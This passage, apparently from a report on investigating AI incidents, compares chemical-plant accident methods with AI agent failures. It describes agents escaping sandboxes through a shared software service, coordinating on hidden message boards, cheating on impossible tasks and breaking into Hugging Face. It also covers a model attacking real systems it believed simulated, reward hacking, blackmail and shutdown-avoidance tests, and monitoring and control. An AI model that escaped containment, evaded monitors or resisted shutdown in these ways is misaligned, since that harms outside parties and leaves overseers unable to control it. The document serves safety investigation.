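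A bigger problem is that the source material is a summary of a few pages, which can't be expected to contain the kind of evidence the CSB gathered at Texas City. The CSB found failures in building location and regulation there only after a two-year investigation.

Earlier reviews also reached different results. Al-Douri and colleagues took 14 of their categories from Bhusari and colleagues' *Process safety incidents across 14 industries* (2021), which found that safety culture and emergency preparedness were the most common factors. *Factors contributing to US chemical plant process safety incidents from 2010 to 2020* (Wang, Henriksen and colleagues, 2021) ranked design and preventive maintenance first. Some disagreement is natural because the reviews covered different accidents, but differences in how they coded causes probably explain part of it.

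The 81-accident review is more reliable for plain facts, such as that 34 of the accidents involved maintenance work and 41 happened during normal operation. It also exposed a gap in a standard model of human error. When contractors opened a pipe at a plant in Charleston, Tennessee, and released silicon tetrachloride, it was unclear whether they or the plant's workers were responsible for making sure the pipe was clean and isolated. The model could represent either group's mistakes but not a failure of coordination between them.

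In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) gathered 487 records of AI agent incidents that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. They searched 17 kinds of sources, including news reports, court records and security advisories, and merged duplicates. Every record needed a source and a supporting quotation. One person assigned or settled the labels and a second checked them, but the second could see the first's answers, so the check doesn't show whether two people working separately would agree.

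In 285 of the records, the event was not an accident but a researcher or company disclosing a weakness or demonstrating an attack, and only five of those involved harm to anyone. The other 202 were attacks in the real world or failures without an attacker, and 179 of them caused harm. The overall share with harm, 38 percent, therefore mostly reflects how many demonstrations researchers publish. Kumar and colleagues say nobody should use the registry to estimate how often agents fail. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in which events count.

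The registry can show what kinds of failure have already happened and whether safety tests cover them. It contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, such as agents that deleted data on their own. All 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a well-known set of security tests, depend on an attacker's hidden instructions. A developer that relied only on those tests would miss the kind of failure that led to the Hugging Face intrusion.

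The registry is of little use for finding organizational causes. Its fields cover how the event began, how independently the agent acted, which safeguards the source mentions and what happened, but not management decisions. In 390 of the 487 cases, the sources don't describe how safeguards performed. The CSB's collection has gaps too, but the law requires every release above a set level of harm to be reported, whereas most of the AI records exist because somebody chose to publish them.

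### Three kinds of factors, and no company

A more detailed scheme might do better. Ezell and colleagues, who also proposed what records developers should keep, divide the causes of an agent's failure into three groups:

- *System factors* come from building the agent. They include training data and feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the software that connects the model to its tools.
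- *Contextual factors* come from the situation. They include how someone defined the task, which tools the agent could use, and the quality of its information.
- *Cognitive errors* are flaws in what the agent did. The agent may overlook something, misunderstand it, choose badly or carry out an action incorrectly.

System and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which lead to the harm. Ezell and colleagues stress that they use "cognitive" only to organize observations and don't mean that an agent thinks like a person.

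Much of the Hugging Face case fits the scheme. The agents' training and the missing instructions to stay within bounds are system factors. The impossible tasks and the insecure software service are contextual factors. An agent that recognized the attack was out of scope and continued anyway made a decision-making error, which the scheme describes as setting the wrong priority among goals.

But the scheme has no category for the on-call staff's advice on June 27 that the evaluation could continue, because that advice was not part of the agent or its task. None of the scheme's 46 factors is a decision by a manager, a lack of staff or a warning that nobody passed on. This is surprising, because Ezell and colleagues say they drew on an aviation scheme whose four levels of causes include unsafe supervision and organizational influences.

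An investigator who uses the framework as a checklist will record that a reward was badly designed, but will not be prompted to ask who approved it or what deadline that person was working to. The investigator could still trace each system factor back to the company, because the framework defines these factors as choices about design and development. It also allows for factors it does not list.

Other researchers have started to fill this gap. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, includes failures of human oversight among its six mechanisms and warns that looking only at models could miss them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the company records an investigator would need, including documented assumptions about risk and the route staff use to escalate a problem. Adding a fourth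 group for organizational factors would be much easier than getting the records to fill it in.

### A map of the Hugging Face intrusion

The table below arranges the known conditions behind the intrusion by level, as in an AcciMap. Most entries come from OpenAI's technical report. "Documented" means a published source establishes the fact, though not necessarily how much it contributed to the intrusion. "Inferred" means the evidence is indirect, and "not investigated" means no published investigation has settled the question.

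| Level | Condition | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Outside rules | EU duties to report serious incidents begin when a company puts a model on the market | Rule documented; effect here not investigated |
| Competition | A developer that adds safety controls alone may fall behind | Inferred |
| Company leadership | Leaders of incident response did not know about the message board | Documented; reason not investigated |
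| Company leadership | It was unclear who could stop a run because of a model's behavior | Inferred from later changes |
| Staff decisions | Training continued after a team saw forbidden internet access in late May | Documented; reason not investigated |
| Staff decisions | On-call staff advised on June 27 that the run could continue | Documented; reason not investigated |
| Staff decisions | OpenAI resumed the tests on July 7 after partial repairs | Documented; reason not investigated |
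| Test design | The agents ran without several safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products | Documented |
| Test design | Many tasks were probably impossible | Documented; any check beforehand not investigated |
| Equipment | The shared software service had flaws that gave agents a route to the internet | Documented |
| Equipment | Agents in separate sandboxes used the same credentials | Documented for May and June |
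| Model | Agents readily cheated when they were stuck | Behavior documented; general disposition inferred |

The shared credentials fail the counterfactual test as a direct cause of the July intrusion, because agents still reached the internet on July 8, after OpenAI had removed the credentials from new work. In May, the credentials had let agents write messages to one another without exploiting any flaw, and in June they had helped an agent gain administrator control. They may have contributed to the July intrusion indirectly, because the research model was in training while the earlier message board existed.

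The gap in the leaders' knowledge is easier to connect to the outcome. A week later, those leaders still did not know what responders had learned about the message board on June 27, much as the day shift at Texas City did not know what the night shift knew. If the leaders had known about the board, they might have watched for a new one after the rebuild or kept the tests switched off for longer.

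The advice on June 27 is harder to judge fairly. Staff may have thought that a test of hacking ability would produce roughly this kind of network scan, although nobody has published their reasons. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) describes the episode as an overridden alert. Its timeline also places 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages under that date, but those figures belong to the board that agents built in July, so the responders could not have seen them. This mistake is easy to make when the later events are well known, and it makes the decision look worse than the evidence supports.

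There are also signs that the danger was foreseeable. On July 1 an OpenAI engineer, Abhishek Bhardwaj, told a conference that models might become overzealous and try to take control of the machines they ran on, according to The Stack, a technology news site. The Stack also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had been warned that its training approach could lead to a hacking incident. OpenAI's technical report attributes the intrusion to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events," which is close to Perrow's idea of a normal accident. But Hopkins's reply about Three Mile Island fits this case better, because the events unfolded over weeks, with several alerts, so staff had time to step in.

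The evidence of commercial pressure is weaker, and nothing published so far about OpenAI is comparable to BP's order to cut costs by 25 percent. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, argues in NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong* that competition gives companies little incentive to impose safety controls on their own. That is plausible, but it applies to every AI developer and doesn't explain why OpenAI restarted its tests on July 7. Nguyen and colleagues note that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. If it fired them for those warnings, that would be important evidence about the company's culture, but they don't connect the firings to any decision in the table.

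Outside rules probably had little direct effect. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says the EU's reporting duties may not cover the research model, because OpenAI never released it. They may cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on the market and played a smaller part in the attack, but a duty to report an intrusion begins only after the intrusion. A duty to report near misses could have brought outside attention in May or June, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that the EU's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm. California's law covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, although a separate clause covers some kinds of deception by a model.

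The lower rows of the table list causes supported by evidence, while the rows about staff and leaders mostly list events without explaining why they happened. This partly reflects what people investigated. OpenAI asked the outside team to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and colleagues went back to June 26 for some questions, but they did not assess how well the safeguards worked or how OpenAI had investigated. OpenAI says it is separately reviewing its response to such incidents.

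The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that the company's report includes essentially none of its employees' reasoning. An investigator using CAST would need that reasoning to explain why continuing the run made sense to the people who allowed it. A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are now looking into the incident and may obtain this information.

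### Poor containment or misaligned models?

Commentators disagree about what kind of failure this was. Nguyen and colleagues see it as a failure of management, in which ordinary technical and operational safeguards broke down one after another. They say there is no evidence that the agents were uncontrollable, and warn that investigators who begin with the model's behavior risk "building the company's defense for it." The journalist Eoin Higgins similarly argues in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (2026) that OpenAI had simply not restricted the agents properly.

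Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack in July that the agents never needed access to the software service. People or other agents could have fetched the software and stored it where these agents could only read it. He also said there appeared to be no monitoring of the environment. OpenAI's later report describes several alerts, so the company's failure to act on them now looks like the larger problem.

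Others think the main problem is misalignment, meaning that the models pursued goals or used methods their developer did not intend. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI is wrong to treat its problem as mostly prosaic. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers say better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

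OpenAI has moved toward this view. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, it says it first understood the intrusion mainly as a security issue, but later concluded that models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

The two accounts are compatible as explanations of this one accident. If the agents had had no route to the internet, they could not have attacked Hugging Face, even if they had tried to cheat. If they had reported that their tasks were impossible and stopped, the flaws in the software service would have done no harm. And if staff had ended the tests on June 27 and not restarted them, the July intrusion would not have happened. All three conditions pass the counterfactual test, so they belong under the same AND branch in a why-tree.

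The accounts lead to different predictions. Better barriers should prevent the next accident if containment was the main problem, but mostly delay it if misalignment was. OpenAI's repairs in early July were an unplanned test of this, and agents soon got around them. That supports the misalignment account, but only weakly, because OpenAI had kept the agents connected to the same kind of service and did not try anything like Keirstead's stricter design before the intrusion.

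OpenAI's later experiments give the containment side better evidence. The company measured how often its models tried to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test, and found that adding the instructions and surrounding software from its products could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100. In the attempts the company checked, a second model reviewing risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. The research model was never a product, but these results suggest the safeguards OpenAI had left out could have made a large difference.

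These results don't settle the matter. About 700 agents took part in the attack, and a hundredfold reduction would still leave about seven. One agent was enough to find the Hugging Face credentials and post them where the others could use them. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But an alert helps only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI had an alert on June 27. Some of these results are preliminary, and all of them come from OpenAI, whose safeguards are in question.

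Part of the disagreement is about responsibility. Nguyen and colleagues are writing for officials who may take action against OpenAI, so they look for people who had control over events. Rasmussen observed that such a search can stop at a different cause than a search for ways to prevent the next accident. Nguyen and colleagues are right that calling an agent "rogue" can distract from the people who built it and decided to keep it running. But a company can be fully responsible for a model's behavior without understanding that behavior, and in that case managing the test better would not be enough to fix the model.

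The misaligned behavior also has organizational causes, since OpenAI chose to train the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. In that sense, management decisions contributed to both the poor containment and the misalignment. But it is hard to show how the training decisions led to the behavior. When a plant manager cancels inspections, engineers know roughly what will happen to the pipes. OpenAI wanted a persistent, cooperative model and got one that also broke into another company. Investigators need experiments on the model and its training to find out how that training led to the break-in.

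## Causes that lie in training and learned behavior

When a corroded pipe bursts at a refinery, an investigator can cut out the thin section and compare its thickness with the design drawing. The damage is in one place, and it is there on ordinary days as well as on the day of the accident. A tendency that an AI model has learned, such as cheating when a task seems impossible, is much harder to examine.

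A learned behavior has no single location in a model. Training adjusts billions of weights together, and weights that contribute to cheating may also contribute to writing good code. Some tools translate parts of a model's internal activity into words, but they are unreliable. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warns that one of the tools it uses can produce made-up text and that another gives only scores for single words. Investigators also have no design drawing to compare the weights with, because developers write down how they want a model to behave, and nobody can specify which weights would produce that behavior.

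A disposition may also appear only in certain situations. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated at puzzles, and researchers found it very hard to stop this by changing the instructions. But most of the cheating disappeared when they had it play against a human, according to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on how to investigate a model's behavior.

Chance also affects how a model behaves. Anthropic has examined several incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. In one, a research model stopped its attack when it recognized that the target was a real company. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped only about 5.5 percent of the time, so someone who read only the original transcript would have thought the model more cautious than it was.

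An investigator therefore has to find out what in the situation triggered the behavior and what in training made the model prone to it. Shortly after the Hugging Face intrusion became public, METR published a list of questions for such investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants to know whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehavior, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes.

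METR says that to answer these questions, outside researchers need to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behavior in similar situations. They also need complete transcripts or the original environments, interviews with staff, and permission to search the training data with AI classifiers. For the most thorough investigations, METR recommends ablations, in which the developer removes part of the training data and retrains the model. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

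Wijk and colleagues had transcripts and interviews, but the origins of the behavior in training were outside their scope. OpenAI also redacted some details of the research model's training and use from their report. The published evidence about that training therefore comes from OpenAI itself.

### Searching the training records

The simplest test is to search the training transcripts and reward records for similar behavior from before the accident. OpenAI reviewed chains of thought, actions and final outputs from millions of attempts in past training and evaluation runs.

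It found that its graders had sometimes rewarded cheating. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs with its own. The agent found a flaw that gave it access to the hidden copy, copied it into its answer and earned a reward.

Agents also earned rewards for probing the computers they ran on. One agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a practice social media site, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent searched its surroundings, found that its browser had far more power over the machine than it needed, and used that power to change the time. OpenAI says this kind of probing was especially common when a tool or internet connection the agent expected was missing or broken.

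Some of these obstacles were accidental. On May 8 an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it could not open because it had no internet access. It kept trying for a long time and attempted to break out through the shared software service. OpenAI says unintentionally impossible tasks like this one are hard to eliminate from training on such a large scale.

The review also found that agents communicated through improvised channels. An agent would leave a note in a shared system, often as a reminder to itself or to test the system. Other agents found the note, inferred that they had company, and began asking for help. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes they carried the habit over to situations where that tool was switched off.

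These records show that the model had behaved in similar ways before July and that training had rewarded at least some of this behavior, so the message board alone probably didn't make well-behaved agents cheat. But the records can't show how much the rewards mattered, because a model that already tended to cheat would have left similar records.

The results also depend on what the investigators look for. OpenAI says hindsight has made it better at finding the types of behavior seen in the intrusion. It also has to decide what counts as cheating. Most of the cases it found involved looking up answers on public websites or in a program's version history, which good programmers sometimes do too.

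A search can miss incidents even when the target is clear. Anthropic first looked for break-ins in about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and reported three incidents in July. In August it discovered that the scan had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, filtered them for signs of internet access, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Few outside investigators would have the resources to run a search of that size, and it would still miss any case that showed no signs of internet access.

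### Trends and checkpoints

OpenAI also found that cheating became more frequent over the training runs that contributed to the intrusion. Out-of-bounds probing of infrastructure rose during part of one run that contributed to the research model. In one such run, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly flat, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

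A flat total can easily hide a change like that. Suppose agents communicate without permission in 20 of every 10,000 attempts throughout training, but the number of serious cases among those 20 rises from one to five. The total would stay the same even though serious cases had become five times as common. OpenAI needed an expanded scale to plot the actual serious cases, so they were probably a small part of the total.

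Rewards strengthening the behavior could explain the rising trends, but so could other changes during training. The model may have received harder tasks or more time for each attempt. It also became more skilled, so it might have succeeded at break-ins it had failed at earlier. And as agents left more notes in the shared service, later agents had more to find. An ablation avoids these problems by comparing two models whose training differs only in the suspected cause.

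Investigators can rule out some of these explanations by comparing checkpoints, the copies of the model saved during training. They give each checkpoint the same tasks in a clean copy of the same environment. If later checkpoints still cheat more, the model itself has changed. If the rate of cheating jumps between two checkpoints, investigators can focus on what the developer did between them.

Comparing checkpoints takes far less compute than retraining, because it only requires running models that already exist, provided the developer kept them. But a model learns many things between two checkpoints, so a difference in their behavior can have several possible causes. A later checkpoint might cheat more because training rewarded cheating, or because the model became more persistent and kept working until it reached a point where cheating seemed worthwhile.

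The sycophantic update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025, shows both the value and the limits of comparing versions. Users soon complained that the model praised bad ideas and agreed with almost anything, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version on April 28. The older version was much less sycophantic, so the update was clearly responsible.

It was harder to tell which part of the update caused the sycophancy. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. That is plausible because people often like to hear that they are right. But restoring the old version undid all the changes at once, so it could not show how much each had contributed.

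A flat trend can be just as hard to interpret. Anthropic looked for the origin of what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing its task, and did not find a single root cause. It found examples in transcripts from reinforcement learning, but the rate did not rise during training. Anthropic took this as a sign that its training tasks do not directly encourage the behavior. The model may also have learned the behavior earlier, and reinforcement learning did not remove it.

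### The 198 unsolved tasks

OpenAI's figures also give a clue about what set off the cheating in July. The 198 of 898 ExploitGym tasks that no model had solved made up 93 percent of those discussed on the message board. If OpenAI counted each discussed task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

For example, if agents discussed 100 different tasks, these would include 93 of the 198 unsolved tasks, or 47 percent, and seven of the other 700, or 1 percent. The ratio of these percentages is about 47, whatever the total. But if OpenAI counted every mention of a task, a few agents that mentioned tasks often could account for much of the difference. The ratio would then reflect how much agents discussed each group of tasks rather than how likely each task was to come up.

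It is tempting to conclude that impossible tasks made the agents cheat. Wijk and colleagues think that they did drive agents to search widely for ways to cheat, and the agents' written reasoning supports this. But several other things could have contributed to the ratio:

- *Time.* An agent that solves its task can stop, while one that is stuck keeps working and has longer to find the message board. OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason could be more likely to join.
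- *The type of software.* Agents often thought of downloading another version of the program they were attacking, which led them to the shared service. If the unsolved tasks involved more programs of this kind, their agents would have found the board more often.
- *Recruitment.* Agents looked for others with the same task and formed teams. This would raise the number of mentions more than the number of different tasks.
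- *Reverse causation.* OpenAI may have included the July runs when it counted unsolved tasks. Agents that spent their time on the message board and never submitted an answer would then have helped keep their own tasks on the list. This effect is probably small, because the list covers many other attempts.

An unsolved task is also not necessarily impossible. The creators estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks were impossible, which would be about 270 to 360 tasks, well above the 198 that were unsolved. Either the estimate is too high or models "solved" some impossible tasks without using the intended flaw, which OpenAI's scoring apparently would not have detected.

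Impossibility may not have been the trigger for the agent that started the main message board either. It had already been probing the shared service for leaked information for about seven hours when it posted its request for help with a task it considered impossible. The task's difficulty alone may have been enough to start the probing.

These alternatives could reduce the ratio considerably, but they probably don't explain all of it. A better test would give matched groups of agents solvable and unsolvable versions of the same task, with the same budget, in a sealed copy of the environment. If the agents with the unsolvable version cheated far more, that would establish that impossible tasks trigger the cheating. Investigators would still have to explain why the model cheats instead of reporting that the task can't be done.

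### Rerunning the model with one condition changed

That experiment would be a counterfactual test carried out in practice. Investigators would put the model back in the situation, change one thing and see whether it behaves differently. Because the model's choices are partly random, they would have to run the test many times with and without the change.

OpenAI found the hundredfold drop in attacks on infrastructure in preliminary experiments of roughly this kind. It changed the instructions and the surrounding software together, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. But it does show that the same weights, unlike a corroded pipe, can produce very different behavior when the instructions and software around them change.

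A test can easily miss a dangerous disposition. Suppose a model attacks infrastructure in 10 percent of runs with basic instructions and in 0.1 percent of runs with a product's instructions. If investigators run it 100 times with the product's instructions, they have about a 90 percent chance of seeing no attacks.

The most detailed published reruns concern Claude Mythos 5. A company that builds security tests for Anthropic had told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration error left it connected. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public site for installing Python software, and fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic believes all fifteen belonged to security companies that check new packages for malware, but one system leaked credentials that the model used to enter its owner's live database.

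The model had written repeatedly that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. If that belief was the reason, strong evidence that the targets were real should have made the model stop.

Anthropic tested this by cutting the transcript shortly before the model committed to its plan, editing the latest evidence and letting the model continue. With more realistic evidence, the model wrote that the target might be real in 88 percent of reruns, up from about 11 percent. But it acted outside its sandbox in roughly 45 percent of reruns either way. It gave up its original plan only when Anthropic added a line stating that the server was live on the public internet. Even then, in 22 percent of reruns it searched for a simulated way to publish the package.

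The model could recognize evidence that the system was real. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident by itself, the copies classified 79 percent of the results as likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labeled only about 1 percent that way. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said about them.

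Other reruns suggest that the model tends to continue what it is already doing. When Anthropic inserted a reminder to stay within the assigned systems, the model stopped immediately in 90 percent of cases if the reminder was the last thing in its context, but in only 40 percent if it had taken three more turns since then. An investigator who tested only the fresh reminder would think that better instructions had solved the problem.

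The main weakness of this method is that the edited transcript still contains the model's earlier misbehavior, so the model may partly be continuing a pattern. Restarting from the beginning avoids this but requires a full replica of the environment. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, built such replicas after Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during one of the institute's own tests in July. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when they asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

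Replicas have another problem, which is that a model that decides it is in a simulation is right. Anthropic ran 150 simulated security tests with Mythos 5, and the model took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of them. In all of those cases, it wrote that at least some of the systems or people were not real. The auditing program was also trying to provoke bad behavior, so the rate in ordinary use is probably much lower. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such actions as important evidence of a problem. The experiments with Mythos 5 support that recommendation, because the model's written belief that it was in a simulation poorly predicted what would stop it.

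Reruns can provide strong evidence about what in a situation affects behavior, but they don't show where the tendency came from. They also have to use the same model. OpenAI has locked away the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and a rerun with GPT-5.6 Sol would reveal little about that model.

### Telling a mistake from intent

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* proposes a field called model forensics, the study of why a model took a harmful action. It calls the action a mistake if the model did not realize it was causing harm, and misalignment if the model knowingly violated the user's intent. The remedy depends on which it was. Suppose a model deletes the code that monitors it. If it was only trying to make a program faster, a simple filter that requires a person to approve any deletion may be enough, but if it was trying to escape oversight, it may look for a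 way around the filter.

The essay lists ten cases of alarming behavior with more innocent explanations. In one, DeepSeek R1 seemed to do badly on a math test on purpose after reading that a high score would affect how people used it. On closer inspection, it had often interpreted this information as an instruction to do badly. In another, models disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down before they finished a set of problems. They stopped once the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority.

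Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in a test where it faced deletion. When researchers removed an instruction to consider how the situation would affect its ability to pursue its goals, the blackmail rate fell from 86 to 18 percent. The instruction clearly contributed to the behavior, but the remaining rate was still high.

Researchers work out what each explanation predicts and then test the predictions. In one investigation, they asked the model Kimi K2 Thinking to add an automatic check to a software library. The check found many old errors in the library and blocked the model's work. Kimi was supposed to fix the errors, but in 13 percent of attempts it bypassed the check, sometimes after writing about how much work fixing them would take.

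Kimi cheated less when there were fewer errors, as it should have if it was avoiding work. It never advised another programmer to leave the errors alone, which it should sometimes have done if it had misunderstood the task. The researchers then let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. If it was trying to hide the cheating, it should have chosen a narrower review after cheating, but it did not. They concluded that the model was lazy but found no substantial evidence that it was misaligned. They also warned that it might have recognized the test or not understood how a narrow review could help it.

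By the essay's definitions, many of the Hugging Face attackers were misaligned, because they wrote that the attack was out of scope but continued anyway. Investigators could test this further by showing the same model a description of the attack and asking whether another agent was allowed to carry it out. If the model said no but still joined the attack in a replica, ignorance of the rules would probably not explain its behavior.

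Mythos 5 is harder to classify. It wrote that nobody real would be harmed, which sounds like a mistake, but it had ignored most of the evidence to the contrary. Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest. The law calls a person who ignores an obvious risk reckless, a category between accident and intent. Anthropic also describes the model's behavior as reckless, which seems to fit better than either of the essay's two labels.

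An innocent explanation can be wrong in the same way as a sinister one, so it needs the same testing. In its first account of its incidents, Anthropic relied on the models' own reasoning to accept the more innocent explanation, but later experiments undermined that explanation.

### Attributing behavior to training examples

Once investigators know what the model does and when, they can try to find the parts of its training responsible. One way is to estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular output. The usual tool is the influence function, which estimates how the output's probability would change if one example had counted slightly more in training. In simplified form:

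influence ≈ g(output) · H⁻¹ · g(example)

Here g(output) is a list of numbers, one for each weight, that describes how to adjust the weights to make the output more probable, and g(example) is the same kind of list for the training example. H describes how sharply the model's training error changes as the weights move, and its inverse corrects for some weights being easier to move than others. The example gets a high score if it pushes the weights in the direction that makes the output more probable.

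*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applied the method to models with up to 52 billion weights. In one answer the paper examined, a model said it would prefer not to be shut down. For a small model, the most influential training example shared a phrase with the answer but was otherwise irrelevant. For the largest model, the most influential examples had related themes, such as the will to survive and AI systems with humanlike emotions. This suggests that an investigator who searched a large model's training data only for matching words could miss the examples that mattered most.

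The scores estimate the effect of a very small change to the training data, and they are less reliable for predicting the effect of removing thousands of examples. Each score also takes a lot of computation, so investigators usually have to narrow down the candidate examples first.

Reinforcement learning adds another problem, because the model produces its own training examples. If the agent that copied the hidden library had failed, the model would have learned something slightly different and made different attempts afterward. An influence score for that success doesn't account for this change in later attempts. Attribution is therefore most useful for listing suspected causes to test by retraining.

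### Retraining without the suspected data

An ablation is the most direct test of a cause in training. The developer trains one model as before and another without the suspected ingredient, then compares them in the same situations. Both get the same amount of training and should end up with similar skills. If only the model trained with the ingredient misbehaves, and the result holds across several repetitions, the ingredient is very likely a cause.

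For OpenAI's research model, the obvious suspects are the rewards for cheating and the training in working with other agents. Since these may have worked together, a good experiment would need four versions:

| Version | Rewards for cheating | Training in teamwork |
|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | Kept | Kept |
| No rewarded cheating | Removed | Kept |
| No teamwork training | Kept | Removed |
| Neither | Removed | Removed |

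If removing either ingredient alone stopped the attacks, both were necessary, which a why-tree would show as an AND branch. If the attacks stopped only when both were removed, either one was enough to cause them.

OpenAI would have to repair the tasks and graders that had rewarded cheating. Deleting the transcripts in which the model cheated would not be enough, because the new model would make its own attempts and could discover the same tricks. If OpenAI removed the faulty tasks instead, the new model would get less practice at hard problems and might attack less because it was less capable. OpenAI would need to add tasks of similar difficulty that did not reward cheating, and check that the versions were equally skilled.

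Training four versions of a leading model, several times each to allow for chance, would be extremely expensive. A developer could save money by starting from a checkpoint made before the cheating increased, or by using smaller models. But a smaller model might be unable to carry out the attack, so its failure to do so would prove little.

Adding a suspected cause to a model's training takes less work than removing it. Anthropic had already trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged reward hacking. It later put this version and eight ordinary Claude models into a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face intrusion, which had an impossible task, a vulnerable software service and a message board with notes on how to attack. The specially trained version attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38 percent of runs, while none of the ordinary models did.

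This is the best published evidence that reward hacking in training can lead to such an attack, because Anthropic changed the training and saw the behavior change. The uncertainty range, roughly 26 to 52 percent, is well above zero. But the experiment shows this effect only in one Claude model, trained with a large amount of rewarded cheating, in a simulation where the attack was deliberately easy. OpenAI's model was trained differently, and its training may have included much less rewarded cheating.

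In *Emergent Misalignment*, a study from early 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, including dangerous advice and the claim that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

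The researchers also trained comparison models. One learned from secure code and did not become broadly misaligned. Neither did another that learned from the same insecure code, but with the user in each example asking for it for a computer security class. The insecure code was therefore not enough by itself to cause the misalignment. It seems to have mattered that, in the original examples, the assistant was harming someone who had asked for ordinary help.

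Investigators who searched the training data only for text about enslaving humans would have found nothing. They might also have missed the behavior altogether in another version of the experiment, where the model learned to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. That model gave misaligned answers mainly when the phrase was present and otherwise looked normal.

### Reproducing a reaction in the laboratory

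Chemical accident investigators also run experiments to test a suspected cause. In December 2007 a reactor exploded at T2 Laboratories, a gasoline additive manufacturer in Jacksonville, Florida, killing four people and injuring 32. The operators had reported a cooling problem shortly beforehand, but the explosion destroyed most of the equipment.

For its 2009 report on the accident, the CSB had a laboratory repeat T2's recipe in a small test vessel that kept in the heat. The intended reaction released heat as expected, but when the mixture rose above about 390 degrees Fahrenheit, the sodium in it began to react with the solvent, which released heat even faster. This supported the theory that the cooling had failed and the temperature had climbed until the second reaction took over. The laboratory could not show why the cooling had failed, so the CSB had to examine the design of the cooling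 system, which had no backup.

Rerunning an AI model works in much the same way, with one advantage. An investigator who has the original model can restart from the same point in a transcript a thousand times, while a chemist has to mix a new batch each time.

Chemists have other advantages. T2's recipe was short, and the laboratory could obtain the same ingredients. The training recipe for a leading model includes trillions of words and millions of the model's own attempts, and repeating it exactly may be impossible. Chemists also know how to correct for the size of the test vessel. A small one loses heat more quickly than a full reactor, so they insulate it or heat its surroundings to compensate. Nobody has a comparable correction for predicting a large model's disposition from a small one's.

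A model may detect that it is being tested and act differently, which a chemical mixture can't do. Investigators can make a simulation more realistic, but the surest way to make it convincing is to connect the model to real systems, which is how these accidents happened.

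## Recommendations and whether they are carried out

The CSB can't order anyone to change anything. After finding the causes of an accident, it makes recommendations and tracks for years what the recipients do about them. It publishes the outcome of each recommendation, so its record shows how much a board can achieve by persuasion. OpenAI wrote its own plan after the Hugging Face intrusion and has so far been the main judge of its own progress.

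### How a finding becomes a recommendation

Under the CSB's *Board Order 022*, a set of internal rules last revised in June 2024, a recommendation is a specific, measurable action for a single recipient, so two organizations can't each wait for the other to act. Staff normally have to show a causal link between the recommendation and the accident. After Texas City, for example, the board asked BP to appoint a director with experience in refinery operations and process safety. Anyone could check whether BP had done so, whereas a request to "improve safety culture" would have been too vague.

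The rules also tell staff to focus on national laws, regulations and industry standards, because these affect far more plants than a repair at one site.

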